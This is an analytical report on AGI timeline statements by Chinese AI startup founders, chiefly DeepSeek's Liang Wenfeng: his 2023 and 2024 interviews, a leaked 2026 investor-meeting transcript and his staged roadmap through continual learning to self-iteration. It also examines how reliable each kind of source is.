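# When Chinese AI startup founders expect AGI: statements from DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and others

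## The Chinese AI startups and what counts as an AGI horizon

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI able to do most of the intellectual work a person can do. Since 2023 the founders of several Chinese startups have named it as their goal. Their companies build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and compete with each other and with far richer American laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The founders have talked about AGI in interviews, at conferences, in letters to staff and in private meetings with investors, but they seldom say when they expect it. In this report, a horizon is any statement of how far off AGI is, whether it names a year or only a vague period. Interpreting the founders' horizons correctly requires knowing something about who they are, what they mean by AGI and how their words became public.

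### The firms and the people who speak for them

DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, is the best known abroad, largely because its cheap V3 and R1 models upset assumptions about Chinese competitiveness in early 2025. Liang Wenfeng founded it in 2023 as an offshoot of High-Flyer, his quantitative hedge fund, which trades using computer models. High-Flyer's profits funded the laboratory for three years, according to the newsletter AI Central's *The Dark Horse Goes Public* (2026). DeepSeek first took outside money in 2026, and by November its valuation was about 615.5 billion yuan (US$91.7 billion), according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026).

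Yang Zhilin founded Moonshot AI in Beijing in early 2023. The company makes the Kimi chatbot and the Kimi series of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Its backers include Alibaba, Tencent and the venture firm 5Y Capital, and The Straits Times' *Moonshot said to eye Hong Kong IPO in early 2027* reported that its last private funding round valued it at about US$50 billion. Yang, born in November 1992, studied at Tsinghua University in the laboratory of Tang Jie, who later co-founded Zhipu, now a direct rival. According to a Caixin Global profile, Yang rarely gives interviews and has no public social-media account, so most of what outsiders know of his views comes from a few long interviews.

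Zhipu, which also goes by Z.ai, is the oldest of the group. Tang, a Tsinghua professor and the company's chief scientist, told a Beijing conference in January 2026 that he and his colleagues spun it out of the university's research in 2019, with strong support from Tsinghua. ChinaTalk translated the talk in *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026). Zhang Peng, the chief executive, also often speaks for the company in public. Zhipu listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and in September it announced a share placement and convertible bonds worth about US$5 billion, as Yicai Global reported in *Z.AI’s Shares Sink on Plan to Raise USD5 Billion* (2026). Its share price rose about twentyfold in under six months, then by November had fallen more than 85% from its June peak. It was still up about 200% since the listing, according to 黃's *智譜從暴漲近20倍到暴跌85%*, an article on the Hong Kong news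 site HK01.

MiniMax, which Yan Junjie founded in Shanghai at the end of 2021, listed in Hong Kong in the same month as Zhipu and has fared worse since. Its shares fell below their issue price in November, according to The Straits Times' *China’s next AI deals clouded by sell-off after Anthropic IPO* (2026). They partly recovered on 4 December, when the company released its M4 model. The headline of The Standard's *MiniMax jumps fourfold on 'most intelligent model', M4 debut* contradicts the article's text, which gives a peak rise of 45.55%.

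StepFun is less well known outside China. Jiang Daxin, a former Microsoft vice-president, founded it in Shanghai in 2023, and its investors include Tencent, 5Y Capital and a Shanghai state fund, according to the Chinese technology outlet 智东西's *曝阶跃星辰或周一启动港股IPO！估值破800亿元* (2026). In January 2026 Yin Qi, a co-founder of the computer-vision company Megvii, became chairman and took charge of strategy and technical direction, so his views on AGI might now steer the firm as well as Jiang's. StepFun builds its models into phones and cars. In June it was reportedly about to file for a Hong Kong listing, and in November it was considering raising about US$500 million.

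Kai-Fu Lee, an investor and former head of Google China, founded 01.AI in 2023, and the search-engine entrepreneur Wang Xiaochuan founded Baichuan the same year. Chinese journalists used to group both companies with Zhipu, MiniMax, Moonshot and StepFun as the "six little tigers" of AI. In June 2026, 节点财经's trade column *阶跃星辰冲刺港股，起底第三股的底牌与悬念* reported that 01.AI and Baichuan had both stopped competing to build general-purpose large models. Anything Lee or Wang said about AGI in 2023 therefore dates from when their companies still meant to build it themselves.

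### One abbreviation, several meanings

A date for AGI means little without the speaker's definition, because definitions differ a good deal. *China's Zhipu AI defies market slump with pursuit of AGI* (Jiang, 2026) reports that Tang, in an internal letter of July 2026, described the next frontier of AGI as the point when AI captures "the aggregation of all human intelligence". No human being meets that standard, so it is well above the ordinary definition. Lin Junyang, who was then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models rather than a startup founder, gave a far more modest definition at the January conference. He said that what people now call AGI is really about solving rare problems, where a user has searched everywhere and nobody can help. A good assistant arguably does that for some people already.

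The meaning of "superintelligence" also varies. Tang told the same conference that combining a computer's storage, programming and fast search might produce "superintelligence", which he described as perhaps exceeding human capabilities in certain areas. By that definition, a chess program could arguably qualify. English-speaking researchers usually reserve the word for systems far beyond people in nearly everything.

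The Chinese phrase for AGI, 通用人工智能 (tongyong rengong zhineng), can also be read as "general-purpose AI", because tongyong can mean "general" or "general-purpose". Some speakers use the letters "AGI" instead, as Yan does in his July letter to staff, according to 凤凰网科技's *MiniMax闫俊杰：不再从公司领取薪酬 直到公司实现AGI* (2026).

### The forms a horizon can take

Founders can answer the question "when?" in at least five ways. The examples in the table are invented.

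| Form | Example | When anyone can check it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A single year | "AGI will be here by 2030." | At the end of 2030, or earlier if AGI arrives |
| A range | "Five to ten years from now." | After ten years, or earlier if AGI arrives |
| A lifetime | "We will see it within our lifetime." | Not for decades, unless AGI arrives first |
| A sequence without dates | "First memory, then learning on the job, then AI that builds its own successor." | The order, as each step happens; the timing, never |
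| A refusal to say | "Nobody can put a date on that." | Never |

A statement counts as a dated forecast only if it gives a single year or a range, because only then can it turn out wrong by a known date. A range such as "five to ten years" depends on when the speaker gave it. Said in 2024, it means 2029 to 2034, and if AGI arrived in 2027, the forecast would have been too cautious. A speaker who repeats it in 2026 has moved the forecast to 2031 to 2036, perhaps without noticing. An undated quotation of such a range is therefore nearly useless.

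"Within our lifetime" is hardly a commitment. A founder who is 33 in 2026 and lives to 80 would have until about 2073. The phrase does rule out the view that AGI is impossible or centuries away, which was a respectable opinion not long ago. A sequence without dates reveals more about the speaker's technical thinking. The sequence in the table, for example, would be wrong if AI systems began to build their successors before they had working long-term memory. But it doesn't indicate how quickly the steps will come.

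A refusal to predict when AGI will arrive can't be checked, but it can be the most accurate report of what a speaker believes. Someone whose estimate runs from 2028 to 2060 may well prefer to say nothing.

Some statements mention both AGI and a number of years without predicting when AGI will arrive. In his July letter, Yan announced that he would take no salary until MiniMax achieves AGI and that, over the next four years, he would give team members personal shares equal to 4% of the company's total. The four years apply only to the share awards. The salary pledge has no date, and Hong Kong and mainland press accounts of it don't define AGI, so outsiders can't tell when it would end. The two years in Tang's letter, sent a day later, are the period for which Zhipu plans to invest in frontier AI research.

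At the January conference, Tang said that a new paradigm, perhaps in continual learning (a model's ability to keep learning from experience after training), would definitely emerge in 2026. He did not say that it would amount to AGI. His forecast can be checked because he gave a year, although "paradigm" is a vague term.

### Catch-up claims

Many statements by Chinese AI leaders are about the gap between Chinese and American models. They often include numbers, so it is tempting to use them in place of the missing AGI dates.

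Zhipu and Tsinghua organised the January conference, AGI-Next. In its closing panel, the moderator, Li Guangmi, asked how likely it was that the world's most advanced AI company would be a Chinese team in three to five years. Yao Shunyu, a Tencent researcher who had worked at OpenAI, thought the probability "quite high". Lin called it "a dangerous question" and added that people are not supposed to pour cold water on everything on such an occasion. When Li pressed him for a number, he said 20%, and that even this was very optimistic. Tang, asked last, gave no figure and acknowledged a research gap between China and the United States. In his talk earlier, he had warned that the gap might still be widening, since most American models are closed and outsiders cannot fully compare them.

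Lin gave a 20% chance that a Chinese company would lead the field within a period ending no later than January 2031. This is a forecast of rank, and it is compatible with any probability of AGI by 2031. If progress stalled everywhere in 2027, a Chinese company could lead in 2030 with a model that falls well short of AGI. An American laboratory could also build AGI in 2028 and keep its lead, leaving no Chinese company ahead. Deriving a probability of AGI from Lin's answer would require a further premise, such as that whoever leads in 2031 will have AGI, and Lin supplied none.

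Expecting AGI very soon can even be a reason to doubt that China will catch up before it arrives. Lin estimated that American computing power is ten to a hundred times China's, and that American laboratories put a huge part of theirs into next-generation research. If he is right, a short timeline leaves China little time to close the gap, while a longer one leaves more.

A Chinese founder who says "we are so many months behind" has not given a date for AGI. Adding those months to an American executive's date does not produce a Chinese forecast, because the founder may not accept that date and may think the American is wrong about AGI altogether. Some remarks about the gap include no timeline at all. Liang told investors in 2026 that the main difference between China and the United States in AI is access to resources, not technical know-how, according to a Reuters report carried by The Standard,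 a Hong Kong newspaper.

### Where the statements come from

Five kinds of source carry nearly all of these remarks, and each is good evidence for some things and poor evidence for others.

- An edited interview can show how a speaker reasons and what he means by his terms, but not what he or the editor removed.
- A leaked private talk can show what he told people he did not expect to be quoted by, but an unofficial transcript cannot prove that the wording is his.
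- A stage speech can show what he is willing to say in front of rivals, officials and journalists; his doubts may stay at home.
- A press remark ties him to a position on a particular day, usually without the question he was answering or the qualifications he attached.
- A filing shows what a company will put its name to under legal liability, which may be some way from what any one founder believes.

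These statements also reached English readers indirectly, which adds to their limits. The Chinese financial outlet Yicai cited a transcript of Liang's remarks to investors, Reuters summarised Yicai's report, and The Standard printed the Reuters summary. The AGI-Next panel went through fewer steps. A Chinese technology account published a transcript of some forty pages, and ChinaTalk cut the discussion to half its length and translated it. The translation still shows Lin hesitating before he gave his 20%, which a press summary would probably omit.

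Letters to staff fall somewhere between a private talk and a press remark, since a founder of a listed company must expect them to get out. Yan's letter pledging to forgo his salary until AGI came out on the Friday when MiniMax announced that it was raising HK$16.04 billion through shares and bonds. The Standard's *MiniMax’s CEO forgoes salary until AGI as shares dive 16 percent* reported a fall of up to 16.41% that day, and the mainland report described the letter as a response to market volatility. Yan may have meant what he wrote, but he was also reassuring employees who own shares. By saying "until AGI", he told them he was staying but gave no estimate of how long.

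Only Zhipu and MiniMax have gone public, so only they have had to describe AGI in a published listing document. Moonshot has filed confidentially for a Hong Kong listing, and DeepSeek is still preparing its own, so the record for Yang and Liang consists mostly of interviews and of remarks that one of them never meant to publish.

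## Liang Wenfeng's published interviews of 2023 and 2024

Liang Wenfeng gave two long interviews before DeepSeek became famous, both to Waves (暗涌), part of the Chinese business outlet 36Kr. Waves published them on 23 May 2023 and 17 July 2024. Yu Lili wrote both articles and Liu Jing edited them. According to Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*, Liang otherwise stayed mostly out of the public eye until a government symposium in early 2025. Until then, most of what outsiders knew about his views on AGI probably came from these interviews. He gave numerical estimates of when AGI would arrive only in the second.

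Each article opens with a long introduction by Yu, followed by questions and answers under thematic headings. The answers contain no pauses or false starts, so they are better evidence of Liang's positions than of how firmly he held them. Yu clearly admired Liang. In 2024 she introduced him as a technological idealist who puts right and wrong ahead of gain and loss, and she seldom pressed him on an answer.

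Neither article gives the date of its interview. In the 2024 interview, Yu refers to events in May as past and to a recent OpenAI launch that had not brought GPT-5, so the conversation must have taken place between May and mid-July. This uncertainty of about two months hardly matters for a forecast in years.

### May 2023: a goal without a date

High-Flyer, Liang's hedge fund, announced in April 2023 that it would build large models, and in May it named the new company DeepSeek. When Yu told Liang that some people would suspect a trading firm of talking up AI to draw attention to its main business, Liang replied that the fund no longer raised much money from the public.

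*The Madness of High-Flyer* (Yu, 2023) reports that High-Flyer spent about 200 million yuan on a cluster of 1,100 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that train AI models. It then spent a billion yuan on a second cluster with about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, commonly thought to be the minimum for training a large model from scratch. Many outsiders assumed that the chips were for predicting prices, but Liang said that a few cards would have been enough for that, and that he had bought the rest mainly out of curiosity about what AI could do.

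One of Liang's business partners told the Financial Times, as Fortune (2025) reported, that Liang used to talk about building a 10,000-chip cluster but couldn't explain his vision beyond wanting to build it.

In the interview, Liang gave several reasons for choosing AGI, the simplest being its difficulty. Many of High-Flyer's original team had worked on AI before they succeeded in finance. Liang said AGI was "probably one of the hardest things we can do next", so the team had asked how to do it rather than why.

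Curiosity was another reason. Liang suspected that human intelligence might be essentially linguistic, and that people are really weaving language in their heads when they believe they are thinking. If so, a system that learns language well enough would be learning to think, and human-like AGI might emerge from large language models. He called this a conjecture that he wanted to test. Asked later what excited him most about the project, he said finding out whether the conjecture was true.

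Liang started with language models because of this conjecture. He thought they were probably a necessary step towards AGI and already showed some early traits of it, and he planned to add models that could process images later. He hedged nearly all of these claims with "probably" or "may". In the short term, DeepSeek planned to replicate GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, and study what was still mysterious about it. He acknowledged that this research would cost much more than copying, because it requires many comparative experiments, while copying from published papers and code takes only a few training runs.

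Yu suggested that it was crazy for a commercial company to do research with no limit on spending. Liang agreed that he probably could not find a commercial justification "因为划不来" (because it doesn't pay), as reprinted in Xinmin Weekly (2025). He said that basic research earns a low return and that OpenAI's early backers had not invested for the return either. He compared buying the chips to a family buying a piano because it can afford one and someone at home is eager to play. He had also talked to venture capitalists and found that many wanted a product and an exit sooner than his plan allowed.

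Liang gave no timeline for AGI in the 2023 interview. Yu asked about chips, electricity bills, hiring, rivals and how long a passion could last, but never about when AGI would come, so Liang's silence is only weak evidence that he had no estimate or was unwilling to give one.

Liang gave two time frames when discussing the industry. He said that by the following year at the latest, both large companies and startups would have their own language models, because the methods and much of the code were public. This was a safe prediction, and it proved correct. When Yu interviewed him again, she counted seven Chinese startups building large models, alongside ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. He also said that startups would find openings in applications at any point in the next 20 years. He was reassuring small companies about their prospects, so the remark should not be read as a long AGI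 timeline, although someone who expected AGI within two or three years might not have described the market that way.

### July 2024: the price war and a second set of reasons

Yu published another interview with Liang fourteen months later. In May 2024 DeepSeek had released V2, an open-source model that Waves said cost 1 yuan per million tokens to run (tokens are the word fragments that language models process). That was about a seventh of the cost of Meta's open model Llama 3 70B and a seventieth of the cost of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. Zhipu lowered the price of one product five days later, and ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent followed with cuts. Liang regarded ByteDance as the first real follower because Zhipu had cut the price of only an entry-level product. He said that he had not meant to start a price war and that DeepSeek still made a small profit at the price it charged.

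The low cost came from two changes to the model's architecture. DeepSeek redesigned attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier words when it produces the next one, which cut its memory use to between 5% and 13% of the usual amount. It also developed its own version of "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the network for each token, which reduced computation.

Liang said DeepSeek did this work because its goal was AGI. A company that wanted to build applications could reasonably copy Llama's architecture and launch quickly, he said, but DeepSeek had to find architectures that got more capability out of limited resources. He estimated that the best Chinese models needed four times the computing power of the best foreign ones: twice as much because of weaker architecture and training methods, and twice again because they learned less from the same data. He described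 the price cuts as a by-product of trying to close this gap, and said selling cloud services was not DeepSeek's main aim.

He also gave a reason for ambition that had hardly come up in 2023. He said that for more than thirty years Chinese companies had waited for Western technical communities to invent things and had then made money from the applications, and that China should start to contribute as it grew richer. He thought the real gap between Chinese and American AI was between originality and imitation, not the year or two that people often cited. That "year or two" refers to China's supposed lag and is unrelated to the two years he mentions later for AGI.

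Liang's estimate of when AGI will arrive is probably less influenced by salesmanship than most. DeepSeek had no plans to raise money at the time, and Liang said its obstacle was the ban on exports of advanced chips to China, never a lack of funds, so he had no investors to impress with an early date. He did want to attract researchers, and he told Yu that the best ones come to work on the hardest problems. To attract them he had to make AGI sound difficult and worthwhile, which he could do without giving a date.

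### "Two, five or ten years"

The interviewer asked Liang about timing late in the conversation, after asking whether progress was slowing. OpenAI had not yet released GPT-5, and many people had begun to doubt the scaling law, the observed tendency of models to improve predictably with more data and computing power. Liang said that he leaned towards optimism and that the industry was developing as expected. He added that OpenAI's staff were not gods and could not stay in front for ever.

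Waves then asked him "你觉得 AGI 还要多久实现" (how long do you think it will be until AGI is achieved?). In the same sentence, it noted that DeepSeek had released models for code and mathematics before V2 and had switched to a mixture-of-experts design, and asked what the coordinates on its AGI roadmap were.

On timing, Liang said "可能是 2 年、5 年或者 10 年" (possibly two years, five years or ten years) and "总之会在我们有生之年实现" (in any case it will be achieved within our lifetime). The English version in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* gives the same three numbers and the same prediction that it will happen within our lifetime.

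Liang offered the three numbers as guesses and committed himself only to AGI arriving within our lifetimes. He qualified the numbers with "可能" (possibly) but used "会" (will) for the lifetime claim, and "总之" (in any case) means that this claim holds even if all the numbers turn out wrong. He didn't indicate which number he thought most likely. Yu didn't ask, and her next question was about what the large-model industry would eventually look like.

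In the rest of his answer, Liang discussed the roadmap, first admitting that even people inside DeepSeek did not agree on one. This fits his description of the company, where researchers chose their own work and could use the training cluster without approval, and managers directed resources to an idea from above only once it showed promise. A laboratory run this way can operate without an agreed route to AGI or an official date for reaching it.

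DeepSeek had bet on three directions: mathematics and code, multimodality (models that handle images and other material besides text) and natural language. Liang called mathematics and code a natural testing ground for AGI and compared them to the board game Go. Mathematics, code and Go are all closed systems in which a computer can check the result. A program passes or fails its tests, just as a Go player wins or loses, so a model can try many solutions, learn which ones worked and improve without a human teacher. Liang thought a system might reach a high level of intelligence by teaching itself this way.

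Multimodality mattered to Liang because AGI might also need to take part in the real world, which is not a closed system, and learn there as people do. He said DeepSeek remained open to every possibility.

In 2024, Liang treated his 2023 conjecture about language as only one of three bets. He did not say that he had lost confidence in it, and he had already planned in 2023 to move on to vision. But he now took seriously two other possibilities, that AI could get far by teaching itself in domains where answers can be checked, and that language would not be enough. If practice on mathematics and code can produce general intelligence, progress could be fast, because computers can generate and mark exercises around the clock. If AGI requires learning from the physical world and from other people, it should take longer, because that kind of learning is slower. This difference may partly explain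 why his estimates for AGI are so far apart, although he did not make the connection himself.

### The answer as a forecast

The table counts from July 2024 to convert each of Liang's numbers into a calendar date. For the lifetime, it assumes that people live to 80. Xinmin Weekly gives Liang's age as 38 in 2023, which fits a birth in 1985. "Our" might also include his staff. He told Yu that the people behind V2 were mostly new graduates, doctoral students and interns, so the last row uses a hypothetical colleague who was 22 when the interview appeared.

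| Liang's words | Assumption | Date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two years | Counted from July 2024 | July 2026 |
| Five years | Counted from July 2024 | July 2029 |
| Ten years | Counted from July 2024 | July 2034 |
| Our lifetime, meaning his own | Born in 1985, lives to 80 | About 2065 |
| Our lifetime, meaning his youngest staff | Born in 2002, lives to 80 | About 2082 |

If Liang lives to 90, his lifetime extends to 2075. Either way, the period he committed himself to is at least four times as long as the longest timeline he named.

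Many English readers saw Liang's answer late, because ChinaTalk published its translation some months after the original and DeepSeek became famous abroad only in early 2025. A reader who counted two, five and ten years from that January would have got 2027, 2030 and 2035.

Liang's prediction that AGI will arrive within "our lifetime" rules out little except the views that AGI is impossible or centuries away. If the phrase means his own lifetime, the prediction also rules out an arrival in, say, 2090, but not in 2027, 2031 or 2045. He did not present ten years as a limit, so if AGI arrived in 2045, all three of his guesses would be wrong, but his firm claim would still be true. Strictly, nobody can show that claim to be wrong until the 2060s or later.

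That reading is a little too generous to him. Naming two, five and ten years implies that AGI is probably not forty years away, and most listeners would take him to mean sometime between 2026 and 2034. If AGI has not arrived by July 2034, it will be fair to say he misjudged, even though his wording did not strictly rule out a later date. His answer is a dated forecast only in this looser sense.

Liang did not say how his three numbers relate to each other, so it is unclear whether the middle one, five, amounts to a forecast for 2029. If they are three separate scenarios that he thought equally likely, he would have put the chance of AGI by July 2029 at two-thirds. Once July 2026 passes without AGI, only two equally likely scenarios remain, and the chance by July 2029 falls to a half.

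Suppose instead that the numbers belong to a single estimate, with a 10% chance of AGI by 2026, 50% by 2029 and 90% by 2034. If July 2026 passes without AGI, 90 points of probability remain, and 40 of them fall before July 2029. The chance of AGI by then is 40/90, or about 44%, slightly lower than the original 50%. All of these percentages are invented, but they show that the same sentence can support quite different probabilities for 2029 and different views of how much the passing of 2026 should have changed his mind.

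Liang did not say in either interview what would count as AGI. In 2023 he spoke of "human-like AGI", and Yu wrote that DeepSeek wanted to build real human-level artificial intelligence, which is close to the ordinary meaning of AGI. But "human-level" could mean a system that matches an average person at most desk work or one that matches the best specialists, and those might arrive years apart. Liang's remark that language models already showed preliminary traits of AGI suggests that he saw it as gradual, so it might have no clear arrival date.

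The two-year mark, the shortest of Liang's guesses, passed in July 2026. He had mentioned it only as a possibility, so this didn't contradict anything he had claimed. He doesn't seem to have believed that this guess was coming true. According to an unofficial transcript carried by Gelonghui, which neither he nor DeepSeek has confirmed, he was still describing a technical roadmap to AGI to investors that spring. The next of his dates is July 2029.

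## The leaked record of DeepSeek's May 2026 investor meeting

In May 2026 Liang spent nearly four hours on a video call with investors who were about to buy into DeepSeek, which had never taken outside money before. He talked for about two and a half hours and then answered questions for roughly another hour. Investors asked him twice when AI would master continual learning, and someone asked in the chat window how long it would take to reach AGI, a question Waves had asked him in 2024. A Chinese transcript spread online in July. Liang and DeepSeek had not confirmed it by late October, so the weight his answers deserve depends on the evidence that he said them.

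### How the record became public

In June, a Chinese outlet called elsewhere (别处发生) described the four-hour meeting, and quotations from the meeting circulated for a month. Late on 22 July, the outlet published 52 of them in *梁文锋四小时投资人会议上都说了什么？* (2026), cautioning that some wording might differ slightly from the original. The full text began circulating that night, according to 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026).

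The leaked record is a 42-page PDF, and *这份42页的PDF，确实很“梁文锋”* (姚, 2026) gives the details that its compiler attached. The recording is a file named "deepseek 0520.m4a", about 3 hours 44 minutes long, and the compiler dates it to 20 May and the transcript to 16 July. Speech-recognition software produced the text, an AI tidied it, and nobody marked who was speaking. The compiler warned that some names and numbers might be wrong. 姚 searched inside and outside China but found neither the audio nor any public confirmation. The copy on Gelonghui does label the speakers, so somebody must have worked them out from the context.

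The best evidence that the content is genuine is a National Business Daily report, *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* (李 and 温, 2026). 李 and 温 obtained a copy and checked it with an institution that had invested in DeepSeek. The institution said that the meeting took place in May and that the content was genuine. This is a single unnamed source, though it was in a position to know. Bloomberg also reported on 22 May, two days after the date on the recording, that Liang had reaffirmed his commitment to AGI and open-source models at an investor meeting.

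Many Chinese readers accepted the transcript because it sounded like Liang. 姚 thought this was a poor test because Liang's public image is so well established that anyone who knew the two Waves interviews could invent lines to fit it. An AI editor could also make loose talk sound more consistent than it was.

Fan and Li (2026) reported in the Bloomberg article *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* that DeepSeek had suspended its second funding round, partly because Liang was frustrated by online reports of his comments to investors. Bloomberg had not verified the transcript. His frustration makes most sense if the reports were close to what he said, though a distorted version could also have frustrated him. Feng (2026) wrote in the South China Morning Post article *Low profile, high AI ambition* that DeepSeek had not officially confirmed the document.

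The second round was to raise at least 10 billion yuan at a valuation of at least 480 billion yuan before the new money. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* says that Liang was reportedly furious about the leak and postponed his plans for a stock-market listing. HK01's *DeepSeek不做｢更賺錢｣的公司* mentions speculation that financiers spread the transcript to attract interest in the round. If so, the leak backfired at first, but DeepSeek brought in new investors by November at a higher valuation.

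The gist of Liang's remarks is therefore fairly reliable, but the exact wording and figures are less so. He does not seem to have expected publication, since the host asked participants not to record their screens or pass on sensitive figures such as the number of chips. But he was seeking investment from his audience, which may have made him sound more confident of success than he was.

### The new employee and Xiao Wang

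Liang told the investors that people define AGI differently but that DeepSeek had still made it the goal. He thought the technical route was fairly clear. He said AI already outperforms people when it is given a clearly described problem, complete instructions and all the relevant context. The difficulty, he said, is the context, because each person might bring decades of background to the call, while an AI would have none.

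Liang gave the example of a new employee, who may need two months to get to know the company and the job. After that, a manager can say "call Xiao Wang over" (小王, "young Wang", a familiar way to refer to a colleague), and the employee knows who that is. An AI hasn't had those two months, so the manager would have to tell it who Xiao Wang is, what his position is, where he is, how to find him and what to watch out for when doing so. Liang said the AI could carry out the errand with all that information, but nobody can supply it for every task. So AI can't yet replace an employee, even if it is better at any task someone has fully written down.

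Liang thought an AI capable of continual learning would spend two months at the company like anyone else, and could then replace people very widely. The transcript is garbled here, and its literal meaning is that AI would replace everyone in the world.

Current models acquire most of their abilities before release, from data that people have prepared, and users have to re-explain the context for each task. Liang said that half of DeepSeek's core researchers were labelling data, and that at this stage progress in AI depended on such work. When an investor asked whether human taste and intuition would still matter once AI could improve itself, he replied that AI lacked continual learning, not taste or intuition. He refused to call any model "next-generation" without continual learning, and said that until it was achieved, DeepSeek could only make its models cheaper, better and faster.

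### The staircase to AGI

Liang described progress as a staircase in which each step rests on the one below. He named the year for two of the steps, both of which the industry had already reached.

| Step | What it adds | Liang's timing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chain of thought | The model reasons at length before it answers | 2025 |
| Agents | The model carries out tasks of many steps, such as writing and testing a program | 2026 |
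| Continual learning | The model learns on the job | None |
| Self-iteration | The model develops its own next version | None |
| Embodied intelligence | Robots do housework and care for the old | None |

Agents use chain of thought, and chain of thought uses the language models that came before it, so each step contributed to the next. Each step also has a limit. Liang said that chain of thought had already taken AI past the best people in olympiad mathematics and programming, but had not reached AGI. He expected agents to follow the same pattern, solving every problem within their reach but still not replacing an employee. He thought the next obstacle was clearly continual learning. He was sure it could be overcome, but said it would take time.

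Liang expected self-iteration to follow, because a model that could learn continually would be able to do everything people can do, including AI research. An investor wondered whether such a model would hit a limit, since its data come from what people already know. Liang thought it could go further, citing the Go program AlphaGo, which had played a move no human had ever seen. He said such a model might have limits, but nobody could see them yet.

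Liang put robots last because building them by hand is exhausting, and after self-iteration the models could do most of the work. He called this the easiest route, one that wouldn't require DeepSeek's staff to work overtime, and said other people might reasonably see it differently. The order is therefore partly a forecast and partly a preference. If robots need less help from AI than he supposes, they could arrive before continual learning.

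The staircase also determines what DeepSeek does not work on. Liang said the company would not work on 3D or video generation, which he considered good business but irrelevant to the limits of intelligence. He also set aside world models (systems that learn how an environment behaves), at least for now. He treated multimodality as a component that products need, like web search.

An investor asked why continual learning had to come before "general intelligence" (通用智能), and Liang answered that after continual learning, general intelligence would be easy. This is weak evidence about how near Liang thinks AGI is, because both men may well have been talking about embodied intelligence (具身智能). Liang went on to say that building general intelligence by hand was tiring, data-intensive and labour-intensive, which is almost exactly his complaint about robots. The investor had also asked whether DeepSeek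 would go on to build general intelligence at all, an odd question to ask a company whose stated goal is AGI.

### A singularity without a critical point

Futurists use "singularity" for a moment when machines begin to improve themselves and progress accelerates out of control. Liang used the word for self-iteration, but said it would be a gradual and possibly quite long process. He said people called it a singularity only out of habit, because early prophets had expected one.

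An investor later asked Liang whether this meant there was no critical point. He answered, "它没有临界点，但是它是非线性的" (it has no critical point, but it is non-linear). He reasoned that AI can speed up AI research, so progress may accelerate later.

Development can keep accelerating without any one version marking a takeoff. Suppose, as a made-up example, that each version of a model cuts the time needed to build the next by a fifth. If one version takes ten months, the following ones take 8, 6.4 and about 5.1. If this pattern never broke, all the versions together would take no more than fifty months, which would amount to a singularity. Liang gave no rate and didn't claim that the acceleration would continue forever. Chip shortages, which he complained about at length, would probably slow it.

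DeepSeek was already trying to use this effect. Liang said many of his staff thought a new model should first be useful to DeepSeek itself, because it would shorten the work on the next one. He called this the fastest way to reach AGI and said he was very sure that DeepSeek needed AI's help to get there. The models did not yet work autonomously but were already useful alongside people.

ChinaTalk noted that the dangers of AGI never came up in the four-hour meeting. Liang talked about AI building its own successors mostly as a way to save labour.

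### What would count as AGI

Liang did not define AGI in his long talk, but he gave two definitions when answering questions. He said AGI must at least be able to learn continually. He also described it by what he hoped it would do, which was to help him develop the next version of the model and, once there were robots, to develop the next robot.

DeepSeek's models were already helping with the next model in May 2026, so they met Liang's test if it is taken literally. But they weren't autonomous, and his description of the staircase suggests that he meant AI doing the research itself. This is a narrower test than the ordinary definition of AGI, which covers most intellectual work. Liang probably saw little difference between them, since he believed that an AI able to learn continually could do everything people do, including AI research. A skeptic might say that a system could become very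 good at improving models and remain poor at running a hospital.

Under his definition, any date for AGI depends on when continual learning is solved and when self-iteration begins, and he gave no date for either.

### When investors asked for dates

An investor asked the first question, which was when a breakthrough in continual learning would come and what innovations it would need. Liang gave no timeline. He said that the whole world was working on it, that learning was a problem rather than a technology, and that its solution would probably combine many techniques.

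Another investor later asked what the greatest technical difficulty was and when Liang thought it could be solved. Liang answered more directly this time, saying that nobody had found a method that really worked and nobody knew who would. He said DeepSeek had many promising ideas but had not got any of them to work. Again he gave no date.

An answer from later in the meeting helps explain why he had none. An investor asked how DeepSeek should divide its researchers between continual learning, which was unsolved, and coding agents, where the target was much clearer. Liang said this kind of exploration hardly needed dividing up, because it used few chips and nobody worked on it full-time. It needed a lot of people thinking about the problem. DeepSeek's staff called it "摸奖", a lucky dip, which unlike an engineering project has no budget or schedule. Anyone could try, and he couldn't say what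 decided who succeeded.

The question in the chat had come earlier, soon after the exchange about the greatest technical difficulty. The host pointed Liang to it, and he read out its two parts, how long AGI would take and whether Chinese hardware could catch up by then. He said Chinese AI models should be able to draw roughly level with foreign ones within one or two years and might be able to replace them as early as 2026. This wasn't very hard with current methods, he said, "但它还不是 AGI" ("but that is not yet AGI"). He said AGI would at least have to learn continually.

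So he began with a date for something else, corrected himself and never returned to the question. The host and the investor did not press him. Momentum Works' *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting*, an English selection from the questions and answers, omits the exchange.

Asked about hardware, he said Chinese chipmakers first had to win confidence in their software and then make enough chips. He expected production to remain the limit in 2026, 2027 and 2028, but doubted that it would still be the limit in five years. Although the question had linked hardware to the arrival of AGI, he did not say that he expected AGI in five years, around 2031. At most, his answer suggests that he did not think AGI was a year away, since he could then have replied that the chips would come too late.

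Liang sounded most certain when he talked about his staff. He said DeepSeek's one essential interest was to keep its team together, and that if it did, it would certainly achieve AGI. He added that money and resources were not the problem and that other setbacks could only delay AGI. The Gelonghui text is garbled at this point, but HK01 gives the delay as half a year or a year at most.

Liang said "certainly," but his claim has several weaknesses. It depends on the team staying stable, so if DeepSeek fails after its best people leave, he can still say he was right. It is also hard to reconcile with his description of the chip shortage as basically unsolvable for now. And he had prepared for the opposite case, telling another investor that DeepSeek could live on selling access to its existing models if technical progress froze. The investors had good reason to care about the team's stability,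 and Liang told them that their funding round had improved it because staff had received generous share options.

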